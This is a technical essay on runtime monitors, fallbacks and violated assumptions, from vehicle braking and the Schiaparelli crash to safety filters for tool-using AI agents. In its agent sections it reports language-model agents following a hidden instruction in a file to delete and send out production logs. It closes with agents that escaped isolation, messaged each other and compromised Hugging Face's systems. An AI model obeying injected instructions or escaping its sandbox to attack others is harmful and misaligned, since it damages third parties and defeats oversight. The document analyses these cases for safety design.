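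Suppose the modelled physics is wrong. The system moves from a state ω, which satisfies J, to a state μ, and the model can explain this step. It then moves from μ to a state ν, a step the model can't explain. If the fallback chooses the command in μ, every state the modelled physics allows next satisfies J.

The second theorem sounds similar but is much weaker in practice. The monitor needs a measurement from ν to detect the violation, and by then the system has left μ. Mitsch and Platzer write that such violations would be recoverable in the model if the fallback intervened when they began. The theorem therefore leaves two things unproved for a system already in ν.

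One question is whether ν satisfies J. If the tank was supposed to reach a level of 0.95 but an unexpected inflow has raised it to 1.05, the tank has already overflowed.

The fallback also may not work from ν, because the conclusion that it does rests on the modelled physics, which does not match the latest observations. Suppose the vehicle starts braking 41 m from the pallet at 20 m/s, on a road that allows only 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, its speed is 19.7 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5 m/s, and the model monitor raises an alarm. The pallet is now 39.0 m away. According to the formula v²/10, the vehicle needs 38.8 m to stop, so it still appears to be in the recoverable region. On this road it needs 64.7 m, and braking is its only fallback, so it cannot stop in time even though the alarm came almost immediately.

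### How far a bound on the model's error helps

The prediction monitor is meant to deal with this problem. Let plant_δ be the physics with any deviation of up to δ from the model, running for at most ε seconds. The monitor accepts a command only if

[plant_δ] J

holds, which means that J is still true after every such run. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system satisfies J and the command passes this check, it satisfies J throughout the next cycle, as long as the real deviation is at most δ. The state ν then satisfies J even though the original model can't explain how the system got there.

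However, this theorem only covers commands that pass. If the ordinary controller's command fails, the fallback takes over, and the theorem doesn't show that the fallback's own command would pass. The designer has to prove this for every state that satisfies J. For the tank it is easy, because draining at a rate of 1 lowers the level whether or not an extra 0.05 flows in. For the vehicle it is false if J is the old condition d ≥ v²/10 and the brakes may fall short by 2 m/s². The designer has to start again with

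d ≥ v²/6

which brings back the limit of 15.6 m/s. A bound on the error therefore helps only if the designer includes it in the recoverable region as well as in the monitor.

There is also no protection against deviations larger than δ. Mitsch and Platzer accept this openly, because no controller can guarantee anything if the real system can differ from the model without limit. An alarm can still start the fallback as early as possible, which may reduce the damage.

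The evidence that the method scales is weaker for the prediction monitor than for the other two. The 2016 evaluation covers a water tank, a cruise control, a speed limit system, train control and a ground robot, but includes a prediction monitor only for the tank. The paper does prove that an algorithm can construct all three monitors when the model's equations have exact solutions and the deviation has a constant bound.

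### Errors that grow slowly

A deviation may be too small to notice in any one cycle. The aircraft example in the 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer shows how a model monitor can miss such a deviation. One aircraft measures the speed of an intruder, which the model assumes to be constant. Each measurement can be wrong by up to Δ, so two measurements of the same speed can differ by up to 2Δ. A monitor that compares only consecutive measurements has to accept any difference up to 2Δ.

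If the intruder speeds up gradually, these accepted differences add up. Over n steps, the measured speed can move by 2Δn without an alarm. The first and last measurements can each be wrong by a further Δ, so the true speed can end up as far as

2Δ(n + 1)

from the model's prediction. In the example, the intruder's speed is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1. After four steps the bound is 1.0, so the intruder could be flying at 1.5, three times the assumed speed, and every check would have passed. In the paper's illustration, the pairwise monitor accepts a drift at steps 6 and 7 and raises an alarm only at step 8, when a single change is too large. A controller that relied on these checks alone would need a safety margin that keeps growing, and soon it could hardly move.

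The remedy is to keep a running estimate. Each measurement rules out some speeds, and the monitor stores the speeds consistent with all measurements so far. The table shows this for a hypothetical series with Δ = 0.1.

| Measured speed | Speeds this measurement allows | Speeds that all measurements allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
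| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 | none |

No constant speed fits all four measurements, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth. The pairwise monitor raises no alarm, because it accepts differences of up to 0.20 between neighbouring measurements and the largest here is 0.10. The first monitor needs to store only the two ends of the remaining interval. If the model predicts that a quantity will change, the monitor shifts the interval by the predicted amount before it adds the next measurement.

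The monitors still miss some violations when sensors are noisy. In simulations with perfect sensors, they classified every step correctly. With sensor noise, precision for the water tank was 94%, so the monitor should have raised an alarm on about 6% of the steps where it raised none.

Both kinds of check also assume that no measurement is wrong by more than Δ. If the speed sensor gets stuck at 0.5, its readings all agree, so neither monitor raises an alarm.

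### Assumptions that only the fallback tests

Some parts of a machine are used only in an emergency. Suppose the vehicle's brakes have a standby battery that takes over if the main supply fails. If the battery dies in March, the vehicle drives as before, and no event in its trace can refute the assumption that the battery works. That assumption may not be refuted until June, when the main supply fails and the vehicle needs the battery to stop.

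The usual solution is to test such parts regularly. Let λ be the rate at which the battery fails and T the time between tests, and assume that each test finds every fault and somebody repairs it at once. The probability of a failure between two tests is about λT, as long as this is much smaller than 1. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it stays hidden for T/2 on average. The share of time during which the battery is dead without anyone knowing is therefore

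average unavailability ≈ λT/2

If λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and emergencies come at random times, the battery is dead in about one emergency out of 23 (0.044) with yearly tests and one out of 270 (0.0037) with monthly tests. These are averages over the time between tests, and by the end of a year without a test, the probability that the battery is dead exceeds 8%.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose a technician measures the battery's voltage every month, but one fault in ten shows up only when the battery has to deliver full power. These faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and go undetected for the vehicle's ten years of service. The average unavailability they cause is 10⁻⁶ × 87,600/2, or about 0.044. Monthly tests that miss a tenth of the faults leave the battery unavailable slightly more of the time than complete tests once a year would.

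Everyday driving tests the brakes only gently. Slowing at 1 m/s² for every traffic light confirms that the brakes can deliver 1 m/s², but not that they can deliver 5 m/s². To test the assumption behind the fallback, the vehicle has to brake as hard as the fallback would, preferably on an empty road. Even then, the result applies only to that stretch of road. The formula suits batteries and brake pads, which stay broken until repaired, but not road grip, which can change from one bend to the next.

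### Failures with a shared cause

A single event can weaken detection and response at the same time. At 16 m/s, the vehicle normally sees 50 m ahead and needs 35.2 m to react and stop. If rain only shortens its view to 40 m, the vehicle can still stop in time. If rain only reduces its braking to 3.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 46.2 m, which is still within its normal view. If rain does both, the vehicle needs 46.2 m but has only 40 m, and it hits the pallet at 6.6 m/s.

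A designer who tests the camera and the brakes separately would find both results acceptable. If each problem affected 1% of driving time independently, they would coincide 0.01% of the time. If rain always causes both, they coincide 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

Adding a second monitor helps less than expected for the same reason. If two monitors each miss 1% of pallets independently, both miss one pallet in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that makes both miss, such as low sun shining into both cameras, both miss more than one in 1,000. Adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly lower that rate.

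Machine learning adds shared causes of failure that are harder to see. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions. It warns of common-mode failure in systems where one model both predicts the future and chooses or scores the actions, because these functions share data and internal representations. In a hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a temporarily hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and the robot may then have too little time to stop. A monitor that used the same internal state would also classify the path as clear, however accurately it computed the recoverable region. A separate distance sensor with its own simple program could also fail, but for different reasons.

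### Margins, simpler fallbacks and repair

The simplest remedy is to leave a margin for error in the model. If the vehicle never drives faster than 15.6 m/s, braking works on any road that allows a deceleration of at least 3 m/s², but every journey takes about 25% longer than at 19.56 m/s, even in dry weather.

A designer can also choose a fallback that depends on fewer assumptions than normal operation does. In the aircraft example, our aircraft can either fly straight on or circle, and the model has a formula for when each is safe. The formula for flying straight contains the intruder's speed, because speed affects when the intruder reaches the crossing point. The formula for circling requires only that the intruder's straight path passes more than one unit of distance outside the circle. The intruder's speed cancels out, because an intruder that stays on such a path never touches the circle,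 however fast it flies. So if the monitor detects that the speed estimate was wrong, circling is still safe wherever this formula holds. If the intruder turns, neither formula applies. Fallback-Safe MPC similarly restricts its recovery policy to measurements that stay accurate after a perception fault.

Instead of preparing for an error in the model, a machine can correct the model and make a new plan. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, built a system that does this for robots. Its plans come from a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the robot meets these requirements". At each step, a monitor compares the previous state, the robot's action and the new state with every assumption that should always hold. If one fails, the system takes four steps:

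1. It stops the current action.
2. It relaxes the assumption so that the change it has just observed counts as possible.
3. It tries to compute a new strategy from the current state.
4. If no strategy exists, it searches for new skills that would make one possible, and a motion planner works out how the robot can carry them out.

In their test, a wheeled robot with an arm carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. Three assumptions failed during a single run, and the robot resumed its task each time.

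| Violation | New plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was about to put down a block | put the block on another table | 17.5 s |
| The full cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | take it back to the loading table | 12.5 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | drive around it | 98.1 s |

Searching for new skills took most of this time, between 10.7 s and 95 s. The search is partly random, and in another run it took 38 s to deal with the empty cup but found a simpler solution.

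At 20 m/s, the example vehicle travels 250 m in the shortest of these times. The robot could wait because it was safe standing still with a cup in its hand. Stopping was its real fallback, and the new plan only let it finish its task afterwards, so repair complements a fallback but can't replace it.

New skills also can't help once the system has broken a safety requirement, because the current state is already forbidden. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's example, an obstacle enters an aisle while the robot is already there, although the two must never be in the same area. This is the same limit as in the theorem on wrong physics, where the system may already be in a state that doesn't satisfy J. New plans don't help against unreliable motors or steering either, since the robot can't carry them out.

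The relaxed assumption is also only slightly weaker than the old one. After the cone moves, the system allows for that same move only when the robot and all other objects are where they were at the time. Otherwise it still assumes that the cone stays put, so someone who keeps moving the cone can interrupt the robot again and again. An earlier method instead asked the user for an extra assumption, for instance that the obstacle will repeatedly leave the aisle, and had the robot wait. No finite trace can refute that assumption, so the robot might wait forever.

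| Remedy | Price | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for model error | journeys take 25% longer | the road allows at least 3 m/s² |
| Fallback with fewer assumptions | the aircraft has to keep enough room to circle | the intruder flies straight |
| Repair after detection | 12.5 to 98.1 s of computing in the tests | the robot can safely wait that long |

### Where the regress stops

Each remedy depends on a new assumption, which can also fail. A monitor for that assumption would need another fallback, which would have assumptions of its own, and so on. No design can remove every assumption, because a machine that acts in the physical world always depends on some things being true of that world.

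The new assumption can still be an improvement if it is weaker than the old one. "The road allows at least 3 m/s²" is true whenever "the road allows at least 5 m/s²" is, and also on many wet roads. Suppose the stronger assumption fails in one emergency out of 100 and the weaker one in one out of 10,000. A designer who lowers the speed limit then reduces collisions from this cause by a factor of 100, although the proof still depends on an assumption.

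Some remedies replace an assumption with a different one that isn't weaker. If a fallback navigates by radar instead of by camera, its proof assumes that the radar works, which doesn't follow from the camera working. Whether the change helps depends on how often each sensor fails and how often they fail together. The designer needs data on these rates because they can't be derived from the proof.

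The regress ends with an assumption that the designer accepts without a further fallback. A safety claim has to state this assumption and give evidence for it. For the vehicle, the evidence might be measurements of grip on every road it uses, and a rule that it stays parked in freezing weather. Without that rule, the claim would be wrong when the roads are icy. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the highest safe speed is 9.4 m/s, and a vehicle travelling at the wet-road limit of 15.6 m/s hits the pallet at 12.7 m/s.

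## Actions that cannot be undone once taken

The vehicle at 20 m/s can no longer stop for the pallet once it is closer than 40 m. A monitor can track the vehicle's approach to that point because the margin d − v²/10 shrinks at a limited rate. Other systems can go from fully recoverable to unrecoverable with a single command, such as when a spacecraft releases its parachute or a program deletes the only copy of a file, sends a payment or reveals a secret. An alarm after such a command can't help, however quick the response.

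The machine therefore has to check the assumptions behind such a command before carrying it out. If an assumption fails at time t and the machine issues the command at time t_c, the alarm is useful only if

t + T_det < t_c

where T_det is the detection delay and blocking a command takes no time. For the vehicle, the pallet sets the deadline. Here the machine sets it, because it chooses when to issue the command, so it can often meet the condition by waiting.

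### The loss of the Schiaparelli lander

On 19 October 2016, Schiaparelli, a spacecraft the European Space Agency (ESA) had built to test landing on Mars, crashed there. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of ESA's inquiry, traces the crash largely to a false assumption about one sensor.

The sensor measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up these rates to estimate the lander's orientation. If the lander rotated faster than the sensor could measure, the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed the lander was rotating at the maximum measurable rate. The engineers believed the flag would stay up for 15 ms, but nobody had recorded its actual duration at the sensor's acceptance or tested the sensor's behaviour at the limit after delivery. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the engineers' model had predicted.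 The sensor stayed at its maximum for about one second, according to an ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes.

During that second the lander was swinging back and forth, but the software counted rotation in one direction only. Its estimate of the lander's tilt was about 165° off, as if the lander were almost upside down. At the same rate, 15 ms would have added an error of about 2.5°, and the inquiry concluded that with an error that small the landing would probably have succeeded.

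This error turned a correct radar measurement into an impossible altitude. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the axis's angle from the vertical. The cosine is 1 when the lander is upright, but at 165° it is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of −3.6 km.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | the software triggers the parachute at about 12 km, and the sensor reaches its limit soon after |
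| 14:46:03 | the lander drops its front heat shield at about 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | the radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | the radar has disagreed with the other sensors for more than 5 s, and the software starts to use its data anyway |
| 14:46:49 | the lander releases its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | the thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | the thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | the lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

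The first two altitudes come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), and the rest of the table from the inquiry.

Schiaparelli's software released the parachute as soon as the estimated altitude was below a calculated limit, and a negative altitude is always below that limit. The planned release altitude was 1.2 km above the surface, according to The Planetary Society's *ExoMars*. Without the parachute, the lander had only its thrusters to slow it down. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), they fired for 3 s instead of 30 s. The software switched them off when the lander's estimated energy, calculated from altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. At an altitude of −3.6 km in Martian gravity, this energy is negative unless the lander is falling faster than about 160 m/s.

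The software had detected the problem in time. The sensors began to disagree no later than 14:46:41, at least eight seconds before the parachute release. But the designers had expected any disagreement to come from a faulty radar. The lander couldn't land without radar, so they had the software use the radar data after a time limit even if the sensors still disagreed. The software combined that data with the orientation estimate, which was the real source of the error. As with the fallbacks in the previous section, the response to the alarm depended on the violated assumption.

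A simple check that the altitude isn't negative could have blocked the release. The inquiry recommends this check and several others, such as one that rejects a change from 3.7 km to a negative altitude within one second. It also points out that the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down.

The software could only have delayed the release, because the lander couldn't land safely on its parachute alone. Between dropping its heat shield and stopping its thrusters, it fell at about 80 m/s on average. But it was not due to touch down until 14:48:05, and it needed the thrusters only for the last 30 s or so. The software could therefore have waited roughly 45 s before releasing the parachute, and used that time to find a better estimate. The inquiry believes the radar could have provided one, since its measurements also contain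 information about the lander's tilt.

The inquiry recommends backup modes for landing with degraded data. It also recommends that engineers analyse every event that changes the vehicle's configuration, including when something has already gone wrong. For ESA's next lander, it suggests ignoring the rotation sensor while the parachute opens.

### When the monitor lags behind the actions

AI agents face the same problem. In these programs, a language model works on a task by issuing calls to tools, which can delete files, send messages or pay invoices. Suppose a monitor reads the record of an agent's steps and takes ten steps to detect a violated assumption. If each step has a 5% chance of being an irreversible call, the probability of at least one such call before the alarm is

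1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

| Chance of an irreversible call per step | Lag of 1 step | Lag of 10 steps | Lag of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

Not all of these calls do harm, but the agent makes all of them after the assumption has failed.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the agent instead makes exactly one irreversible call every 20 steps, the average rate is still 5%, but ten consecutive steps include such a call half the time. If it makes ten in a row once every 200 steps, the probability falls to 9.5%, though the agent may then make several irreversible calls before the alarm. More seriously, the violation can itself change the rate. If the agent reads a file with hidden instructions to delete everything, its usual rate of deletions does not predict how much it will delete next.

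To avoid detecting a violation only after an irreversible call has run, a designer can hold each such call until the monitor has checked it and all earlier steps. Suppose each step takes 2 s, the monitor finishes checking it 20 s later, and one step in 20 is an irreversible call. Holding only the irreversible calls adds 20 s to every 40 s of work, for a total of 60 s. Holding every call would stretch the same work to 440 s, so it is important to know which calls are irreversible.

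Classifying an action as reversible is a new assumption, and it can be wrong. For example, moving a file looks reversible, but it can overwrite another file of the same name. Holding a call until the monitor has checked it also doesn't help if the monitor misses the violation. And circumstances can change while a call waits, as when somebody edits the account number on an invoice after the monitor has approved the payment. The system must therefore carry out exactly the call that the monitor checked, with the same data.

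### A certificate that covers every agent

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) describes a method that checks every tool call before it runs and calculates how much risk remains.

An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" and "the agent has confirmation". Each combination of answers is a state. The agent's possible calls form a finite list of actions, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. A *permitted-action map* D lists the actions allowed in each state, always including HALT, and a filter (a kind of shield) blocks all others.

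A state is unsafe if a harmful, irreversible call has already happened. These states are *absorbing*, which means that no action leads out of them, not even HALT. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability with which any agent that obeys D can reach an unsafe state within k steps from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

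where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′.

Suppose an agent's command to change folders has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong folder, where deleting a file does irreversible harm. If the map allows deletion there, the worst possible agent keeps changing folders until it lands in the wrong one and then deletes a file. The probability that it does this harm within ten steps is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If the map forbids deletion in that folder, the probability is zero.

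Nobody knows the probabilities P exactly, so the method estimates them from logs and uses the worst values consistent with the logs. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, the model contains 20 uncertain combinations of state and action, and the designer wants 95% confidence. The method then raises the estimated probability of the worse outcome by up to 2.9 percentage points if the logs contain 4,000 uses of the call, and by up to 18 points if they contain 100. If the logs contain too few uses, the method treats the call as always leading to the worst outcome the engineer has listed for it. An algorithm then removes actions from the map until the calculated risk is at most a chosen limit ε.

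The guarantee is

P(every agent that obeys D has a risk of at most ε within T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability concerns the logs. With δ = 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that the logs are so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong. The bound covers every agent that obeys the map, so, as with Wan and colleagues' gate, a company can replace its language model without new calculations, provided the new one can't bypass the filter. PROBGUARD instead learns a model of one agent's behavior, and that model may become outdated when the agent changes.

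The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier.
- Unsafe states are permanent.
- HALT works and is safe in every state that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds in the same way to every agent.
- The engineer has listed every possible outcome of each call.

It is safe to assume that harm is permanent, because the bound on reaching an unsafe state still holds if someone can repair the damage afterwards. If the other assumptions are wrong, the calculated risk can be too low.

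If earlier events do affect the probabilities, the designer can state a tolerance η for this effect and add Tη/2 to the bound, where T is the number of steps and η is the sum of the differences between the outcome probabilities under two different histories. For a task of ten steps, an η of 0.01 adds 5 percentage points, which would use up the whole 5% risk limit in the paper's file-system test. Baheri and Wei also test logs for such effects. When they deleted the fact "the agent has confirmation" from their model, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. They note that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can never prove that a set is adequate.

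The facts must also be current when the filter uses them. If one fact is "nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions" and a monitor takes ten steps to establish it, the filter's information is out of date. The agent would have to wait, as in the previous calculation.

### How the filter performed

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The method calculated from 12,000 logged runs that the risk was at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 sets of logs of this size and 100 smaller sets, and the true risk never exceeded the calculated bound. Because the method was this cautious, its map forbade about half of all combinations of state and action.

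They then built a simulated file system where an agent had to make an authorised change to production files. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent and contained no harmful sequences. The table compares filters built from these logs, each tested against an agent trying to do harm.

| Filter | Harm by the hostile agent | Forbidden combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 100% | 0% |
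| Forbids any action with fewer than 10 logged uses in that state | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 4.2% |

The filter that uses the estimates as if they were exact fails because it treats events that were never observed as impossible. Schiaparelli's engineers made a similar mistake when they didn't plan for a saturated sensor.

In the last test, small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, replaced the scripted agent. In 39 of 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The table shows the results when each model always picked its most likely answer.

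| Agent | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did harm only when it read the hidden instruction, which it followed in 31 of the 39 cases. The filter blocked the deletion every time. The filter also made the 3-billion-parameter model more successful. That model had been changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the filter blocked the call and let it try again, it went back and asked.

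With the filter, none of the seven agents tested did any harm in 1,050 runs, so their average rate of harm is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the filter works in this file system, but the file system has only six tools and a handful of facts. A real company's systems would need many more of both, and a missing fact or outcome would invalidate the bound.

### When halting does harm

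Baheri and Wei's agent can always stop safely, unlike a lander in mid-air. Other tasks are unsafe to stop only when they are partly done. An agent that halts after taking money from one account but before paying it into another leaves the money missing. If it has switched off an alarm system for maintenance, halting leaves the building unprotected until a person takes over, which may take hours at night.

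The proof that a suitable map always exists also relies on this assumption. Under it, a map that permits only HALT has zero risk, so the algorithm can always find a map that meets the limit. If halting is dangerous in some states, the proof fails, and there may be no map with an acceptable risk. The filter also can't force an agent to finish a sequence of calls it has started. The designer needs a separate, verified program that can complete or reverse the sequence, and the filter should permit the first call only when that program is ready, much as the vehicle in the earlier example enters a railway crossing only with a checked plan for reaching the other side.

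Halting is also wrong if the system is already unsafe but somebody can still correct it. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. Recovery takes several actions, and the lines stay overloaded in between. A gate that permits an action only if it removes every overload therefore blocks the first step, and the grid never recovers.

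Their gate tries each action on a simulated copy of the grid before applying it. It permits the action if no new line becomes overloaded and no overloaded line gets more than about 5% worse. In 120 runs that required several actions, the grid recovered every time with this gate and never with the strict one. A gate that checked only the total overload succeeded in 96. The total can fall while one line gets much closer to failure, as when overloads of 10 and 10 become 19 and 0.1.

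Each check takes at most 30 ms, so the gate adds almost no delay to an agent that runs on a language model. But it checks only one action ahead, and its 5% allowance can accumulate to almost 50% over the eight steps of a run. The simulated copy also matched the grid exactly in these tests, which no model of a real grid would do.

### What rollback can and cannot restore

If a system can undo an action, it may not need to check the action beforehand. *Rollback* restores an earlier state, for example from a backup. *Compensation* offsets the action with a second one, such as a refund for a payment.

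| Action | Remedy | What the remedy leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | restore the last backup | the loss of any changes since then |
| Paying the wrong person | ask for a refund | the whole loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Revealing a password | replace it | anything that someone did or copied with the old one |
| Revealing a medical record | none | other people's knowledge of its contents |

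Rollback works only on data that the system controls. Once someone else has read a secret, restoring the database doesn't make it private again. Even for ordinary data, rollback needs a backup that the agent can't delete and that somebody tests regularly.

A designer can also turn a single-step loss into a gradual one. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a day and payments go out an hour after the agent orders them, a monitor that lags by 20 s has plenty of time to restore the files or cancel the payment. The original timing condition applies again, with the day or the hour as the time available. Similarly, a message held in an outbox can be cancelled until it is sent.

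### A late alarm in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws, on the assumption that the agents were isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), a group of outside researchers, write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were "meant to be fully isolated from one another". OpenAI also intended to keep them off the internet.

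The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | an agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | agents in training runs have gained unintended access to the internet |
| Late May | a team at OpenAI observes both kinds of activity |
| 27 June | an alert leads staff to a test in which agents are exchanging messages, but they advise that it need not stop |
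| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 7 July | the tests resume |
| 8 July | agents again exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | a new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

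In July, the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems three days after the isolation failed again, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came only after eleven days. The assumption had already proved false in May, about two months before the attack. The evidence was available, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

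Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and access keys, and OpenAI could rebuild its own compromised servers. But the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into a public dataset. Deleting those copies would not remove any copies other people had made while the data was public.

Stopping these tests would have wasted little more than computing time, so it was safe to stop them at any point. After the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network connections from this research environment, which takes effect before an agent can reach another company's systems.
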